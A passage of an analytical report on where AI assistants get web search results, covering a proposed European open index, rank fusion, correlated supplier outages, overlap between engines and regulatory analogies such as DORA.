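More than two thirds of the benefit is therefore to society, in areas such as Europe's digital independence, and these figures are the hardest to believe. To value a fairer search market, for example, the consultants started from the fines that large search engines had paid for unfair practices and treated them as the most the index could be worth. They used EU research budgets in a similar way. They describe the resulting values as a "best case-scenario" but conclude that the overall result is a lower bound, which is hard to justify when most of the total is a best case.

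The consultants also acknowledge that some benefits might count as both economic and social, and they made no deduction for the overlap. They still found a net gain when they halved all benefits and raised costs by 50 percent, but that test includes half of the social benefits. With no social benefits and half the economic ones, the index would lose about €350 million.

Several of the forecast's commercial assumptions already look doubtful. It assumes a public launch in 2025 and an index with half of Google's coverage. If Google's index holds 400 billion documents, half of that is nearly 19 times what the project had indexed by 2026. The consultants also expected most large companies to pay for a premium version, which the current licence rules out. They interviewed 11 people at potential customers. Most liked the idea, but they wanted an index comparable to commercial ones such as Bing's.

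The forecast also doesn't model a wholesale shift from search engines to language models. This omission could make it too pessimistic, since AI companies need web data and can pay for it, or too optimistic, if people stop using the small search engines that would have been the index's likely customers.

A public index could still be a good investment, even though the study finds that direct income wouldn't repay the initial investment within ten years. Governments pay for many things that never recover their costs from users. But the case for funding it depends on how much Europeans value having an alternative to Google and Microsoft, and the €4.5 billion figure doesn't measure that with any precision.

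### Commercial alternatives in Europe

Qwant, a French search engine, spent years building an index but still used Bing's to fill the gaps in 2024, according to Hendriksen and colleagues. That November, Qwant and Ecosia announced a joint company, European Search Perspective, to build a European index, beginning with French and German. Ecosia began showing results from the new index to some users in France in August 2025.

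A commercial index of this kind avoids some of the legal trouble because it can sell ranked results without handing over whole pages. Its owners also run search engines, so it has customers from the start, and the owners can use people's searches to improve it as far as their privacy promises allow. Starting with two languages makes the task much smaller. A French index needs to include the French notice about a baby monitor, but it can leave out most of what the rest of the world has written about it.

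The drawback Lewandowski identified is that customers get results in an order someone else has chosen, and that the owner can raise its prices or close the service, as Microsoft did with Bing's API. European ownership doesn't remove that risk, but it puts the supplier within reach of European courts and regulators.

Mojeek shows that a small company can maintain an independent index for a long time. It announced in 2022 that its index had reached five billion pages, about half the number now in the Open Web Index, and it sells access to other companies. Hendriksen and colleagues describe Mojeek's and Qwant's indexes as only a fraction of the size of Google's. An assistant could use either to supplement another index, but would miss many obscure pages if it relied on one alone.

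### Objections to a public index

Even a very large open index would lack search data, because its operator sees which files people download but not what users of the resulting search engines type or click. Dividing searches among many small services, as Lewandowski prefers, would make this worse. Suppose new search engines together win 10 percent of all queries, and 200 people type a certain rare query each month. A single new engine would receive it 20 times, but ten equal ones would receive it only twice each. The ten could pool their records, at some risk to their users' privacy.

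The EU order offers only a partial solution. A search engine built on the open index could apply for Google's search data, but it couldn't pass that data on, so the shared index wouldn't improve. The index's operator probably couldn't apply, because it doesn't have a search service with 50,000 monthly users.

For common queries this may not matter much. Hendriksen and colleagues cite 2010 research in which 10,000 domains received about 80 percent of users' clicks, and they plan a "core index" of such sites. Yu and colleagues found that language models can also judge the relevance of pages that few people have clicked. Neither approach helps if the page that answers a rare question isn't in the index.

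Openness could also make manipulation easier. Someone who plants a false page can usually only guess why Google ignored it. With an open index, they could download the files, check whether the page was there, and test changes on their own computer until it ranked first. They could also exploit the upload feature. Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that staff could review a few official indexes and that users could award stars to good ones, but a determined manipulator can also obtain stars dishonestly.

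On the other hand, researchers could search the same files for groups of planted pages, which they can't do with Google's index. If services ranked pages differently, a page designed to fool one might not fool another. Running an experiment like Guerra and colleagues' on an open index could show which effect is stronger.

A government that funds an open index might press its operator to drop embarrassing pages, or threaten to cut its budget. Lewandowski proposed a board of trustees drawn from the index's users, so that the operator couldn't decide alone what to make available. Open files would also help, because anyone who kept an earlier copy could see that a page had gone. When "tank man" disappeared from Bing's image search, outsiders could see only that the results were empty. But people have to be looking for a deletion to notice it, and the operator will also have to delete many pages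 for legitimate reasons, such as privacy and copyright.

A public index could also become a single point of failure. If a hundred search engines used the same shards, a website that blocked the index's crawler would disappear from all of them. The frontier at CERN is a weak point too, because crawlers at every centre get their addresses from it.

However, a technical fault in the index would do less immediate harm than Bing's did in 2024, because services that had downloaded the index could keep answering questions from their own copies, which would only gradually go out of date. A loss of funding would look much the same to users. The search engines would still work, and a parent who asked about the Lumo 3 would get a normal-looking page of results, but it would include nothing published after the funding ended.

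## Would using several suppliers make assistants more reliable?

An open index would give assistants one more supplier, but they can already buy from several. A second supplier protects well against a breakdown at the first, as long as the two don't share an index, a cloud provider or some other component. It helps less with false or missing pages, because the assistant still has to work out which supplier is right.

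### Four ways to keep answering

The simplest way to use several suppliers is to keep some as backups. The research agent in *InfoAgent* (2025) sends most searches to Google and uses Brave and Bing when Google returns nothing. This would help if Google had no results about this morning's recall of the Lumo 3 baby monitor, but not if Google returned false results, as it does to some scrapers.

An assistant can also query several indexes every time and merge the results. The developer Bozdogan writes in the blog post *Nine Search Backends, Nine Different Webs* that the search engine Kagi combines two small indexes of its own with results from other search companies.

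Different engines' relevance scores aren't comparable, so a common merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each page's position:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

The sum covers every list that contains page d. The constant k is usually 60, a value that *IteraSim RAG* (2026) takes from the method's inventors. Here is the method applied to three results from two indexes:

| Page | Index A | Index B | Score |
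|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's review | 2nd | 1st | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| Shop page | 3rd | 2nd | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| This morning's recall notice | 1st | Not crawled yet | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The notice drops from first place to last. Any page in both top tens outranks a page that only one index has, because even two tenth places score 2/70, or 0.0286. *MTRACE* (2025), which describes a search system for multilingual archives, counts this boost for recurring pages as a benefit. It usually is, but it also lowers the rank of news that only one crawler has reached. If the software passes only the top two pages to the model, the parent won't hear about the recall.

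Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured how often merging makes results worse by combining a keyword search with a search by meaning on seven collections of documents. Their best method improved the average ranking, but on 13 to 48 percent of queries, depending on the collection, it ranked relevant documents lower than the better of the two searches had. Reciprocal rank fusion did even worse when one search was clearly stronger. Both searches covered the same documents, so the percentages may not hold for web indexes. The harm was most likely on queries that only one search could answer, which is also the problem with the recall notice.

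If every supplier is down, the assistant can use stored pages, which stay useful longer for some subjects than for others. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the pages Claude cited about consumer electronics had a median age of 62 days, so a two-month-old cache would lack about half of them. For cars, the median was 148 days.

The last option is to answer without search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models. Each model answered the same 1,000 prompts, then answered again, with search turned off, those on which it had searched. GPT-5.3 had searched on 14 percent of prompts, and its factuality score on those fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 without search. Grok and DeepSeek also lost at least half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had searched on 83 percent and scored slightly higher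 without search, though its answers were less complete. Language models scored the answers, and their scores were within a point of human judges' scores only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so Claude's small gain is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Averages also hide the worst cases. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. The model correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. But when asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it answered that he was alive. An assistant that can't search should therefore tell the user so, and for a recall it should refer the parent to the manufacturer or the safety regulator.

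### How often would three suppliers fail together?

Suppose three suppliers are each down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together about once in a billion moments:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

Now suppose 5 percent of each supplier's downtime has a common cause that stops all three. That alone gives:

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

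The chance that the remaining failures coincide is too small to matter. Over a year, the difference looks like this:

| Suppliers | No search at all, if failures are independent | No search at all, if 5% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Two | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Three | 0.03 seconds | 26 minutes |

When suppliers share a common cause of failure, adding a third prevents only about half a minute of downtime a year. Reducing the common cause from 5 percent of failures to 1 percent would prevent about 21 minutes. The 5 percent is an illustrative assumption, but for any similar figure, removing a shared part prevents more downtime than adding another supplier.

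The calculation also assumes that the backup can handle the extra traffic. If many assistants chose Brave as their backup for Bing, an outage at Bing would send all their searches to Brave at once, and Brave might fail too.

### Parts that suppliers share

Some seemingly separate suppliers resell the same index or copy the same Google results. Scrapers may also rent the same proxies, and an outage at Cloudflare can cut off several assistants at once.

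Shared cloud providers are harder to spot. Two companies with separate crawlers may run their search services in the same data centre, and their customers may not find out until the data centre fails.

The assistant's developer can also accidentally introduce a shared point of failure. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested an agent with three search suppliers but opened every page through one service, Jina Reader, which made the comparison fair. A product built the same way would lose access to full pages from all three suppliers whenever Jina failed.

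### Do different engines find different pages?

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of sources using rank-biased overlap. This measure runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and gives more weight to the top-ranked sources.

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Google Search and Bing | 0.14 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.15 |
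| Google Search and Gemini | 0.21 |
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 0.23 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.52 |
| Google Search, run twice | 0.86 |

Low overlap is poor evidence that two assistants use separate indexes. Google and Bing return very different pages, with an overlap of 0.14, but AI Overviews and Gemini, which both search Google, have an overlap of only 0.15. The difference between these figures is not meaningful, because the Bing comparison covered only 100 queries, while the comparisons between Google's products covered more than 7,000.

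Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For 1,000 requests for product rankings, they compared the websites each assistant cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0 percent for GPT-4o, 11.1 percent for Gemini, 12.6 percent for Claude and 15.2 percent for Perplexity. Claude's sources overlapped slightly more with Google's than Gemini's did, even though Gemini searches Google and Claude uses Brave.

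Overlap looks higher when researchers combine results from many queries, because the same popular websites keep appearing. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that AI Overviews shared 68 percent of their 100 most-cited websites with Google's ordinary results, while OpenAI's search model shared 25 percent.

Switching suppliers can also remove whole websites from an assistant's search results. Amani and colleagues found, in conversations donated by 613 users, that Reddit and YouTube were the leading sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but were absent from Claude's.

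### Does variety improve the answers?

Low overlap between two indexes' results could mean that the second index finds good pages the first missed, or that it ranks worse pages highly. It is more useful to test whether the second index leads to correct answers that the first didn't.

Selvam and Ghosh come closest to testing this. They gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with search from Brave, then Tavily, then Firecrawl. It answered 25, 25 and 26 correctly, but not the same ones:

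| Suppliers that led to the correct answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 10 |
| Exactly two | 12 |
| Exactly one | 22 |
| None | 56 |

Choosing a correct answer whenever any supplier led to one would have given 44 correct answers. If success with one supplier had been independent of success with the others, the agent would have answered about 58 questions correctly with at least one supplier, and one or two with all three. The suppliers were therefore partly independent. Some of the gain may also come from having three attempts at each question.

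The main difficulty is picking the right answer from the three runs. An assistant that replied only when two of them agreed would have given 22 correct answers, fewer than with the best single supplier, though it might also have made fewer mistakes.

How a supplier presents its results also matters. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), an agent scored 57 percent on a set of general research tasks with Brave's search API, 58 percent with Exa's and 64 percent with Tavily's, with nothing else changed. The researchers credit much of the difference to Exa's and Tavily's summaries, which often saved the agent from opening a page. A developer might get the same improvement by summarising Brave's results.

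Different sources can produce similar answers. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the lists ChatGPT gave in repeated answers to the same request. Among runs that used the same search query, the lists overlapped by 0.82 on average when the runs cited the same websites and by 0.77 when they cited different ones.

The model's training may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues swapped the names of two products or companies throughout the pages they gave GPT-4o. Its rankings shifted by an average of 2.6 places for well-known subjects and 4.6 for obscure ones. A second index should therefore matter most for obscure subjects, because the model learned less about them in training.

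### Can agreement expose a planted claim?

Agreement between indexes is useful evidence only if they are independent. Suppose an index returns a true claim about the Lumo 3 80 percent of the time and a planted false one 20 percent of the time (invented figures). If a claim is equally likely to be true or false at the start, finding it in one index raises the chance that it's true to 80 percent, and finding it in a second, independent index raises that to 94 percent. If the second supplier resells the first one's results, the chance stays at 80 percent.

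Even separate crawlers visit the same popular websites, so a false post on one of those sites can enter several indexes. That may be how some of the claims Liu and colleagues planted reached several assistants.

Requiring indexes to agree can also make an assistant leave out true information, since a genuine recall notice may be in only one index for its first few hours. The assistant would do better to open the original page when the indexes disagree.

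Counting only the sources that support a claim, instead of all the sources in the answer, also helps. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't happened yet. The Overview cited several sources, but only a satirical Facebook post contained the claim. Looking for a second source for the result would have exposed the problem without a second index.

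### Money, delay and privacy

Using a second supplier only as a backup is much cheaper than merging its results into every search. Suppose an assistant makes 30 million searches a day and can buy from a second supplier for $5 per 1,000 searches, Brave's lower price in 2025. Sending it every search would cost $150,000 a day. If the main supplier were down 0.1 percent of the time, using the second only during those outages would cost an average of $150 a day, although the second supplier might charge more to reserve capacity.

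Merging can also increase the cost of running the model. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the agent used 54,000 to 60,000 tokens per question with each supplier, so running it separately with all three took about 172,000.

A merged search has to wait for the slowest supplier, unless the software proceeds with the results it already has. If each of three suppliers is independently slow 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of merged searches will be slow (1 − 0.95³). The wait may be short, since Peec lists a response time of under 165 milliseconds for 95 percent of Web IQ's searches. With a backup supplier instead, users wait longer only when the main supplier fails.

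Merging also sends every query to more companies. Amani and colleagues found that assistants take many of their search terms from earlier in the conversation. If the parent had mentioned that the baby was premature, that detail could appear in a query about monitors. A backup supplier would receive such queries only when the main supplier failed.

### Rules on disclosure and continuity

Banks have a similar problem, because many of them depend on the same few technology companies. The EU addressed this in 2022 with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*. The UK has a separate regime for "critical third parties", but both regimes are only analogies for AI search.

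| Tool | In finance | In search for AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of suppliers | EU firms keep registers that regulators can use | Voluntary; Anthropic names Brave, while OpenAI's list includes no search supplier |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for the UK's critical suppliers | Voluntary; Cloudflare explained its 2025 failure, but Microsoft gave little detail about Bing's in 2024 |
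| Notice before a service closes | EU contracts must set a minimum period | Depends on the contract; Microsoft gave 91 days |
| Stress tests | Compulsory for the UK's critical suppliers | No known requirement |
| Direct oversight of critical suppliers | In force in the EU and UK | None for this purpose |

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how EU regulators used registers to see which suppliers financial firms relied on, then considered how easily firms could replace them. A similar register for assistants could reveal that three apparently separate search APIs all depend on Google. Assistant companies could give it to a regulator in confidence, so that people who plant false pages couldn't use it to choose their targets.

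The UK's regime for critical third parties already covers parts of Google and Microsoft. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle companies as the first four suppliers to be overseen, starting July 13. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the total reached nine in November. But the regime covers only services to UK financial firms, so it doesn't extend to the searches Microsoft runs for ChatGPT.

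A notice period helps only if it is long enough to change suppliers. DORA requires financial firms to plan for a supplier's failure, declining quality or departure, according to the text on Springlex. But moving to a new supplier often takes longer than the contract's notice period, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*. For search, 91 days may be enough to switch to a similar API, but it is far too short to build an index, which took Brave about two years.

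Some binding rules for search resemble these tools. The US judgment requires Google to offer qualified competitors five-year licences for its results, and the UK's ranking rules require Google to warn website owners about important changes. Neither requires a search company to warn all its API customers before closing a service.

Stress tests could reveal the most. The UK's critical suppliers must test how they would cope with serious disruption, and Celent's *Operational Resilience* describes exercises that include a sample of their customers. An AI company could run a similar test by cutting off its main search supplier for an hour. This would show whether the backup can handle the traffic, whether it shares a component with the main supplier, and whether the assistant tells users when it can't search.

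Oversight also costs money. UK regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Google could afford such costs much more easily than Brave or Mojeek. If the same duties applied to every search supplier, they could drive out some of the independent indexes that assistants need as backups.
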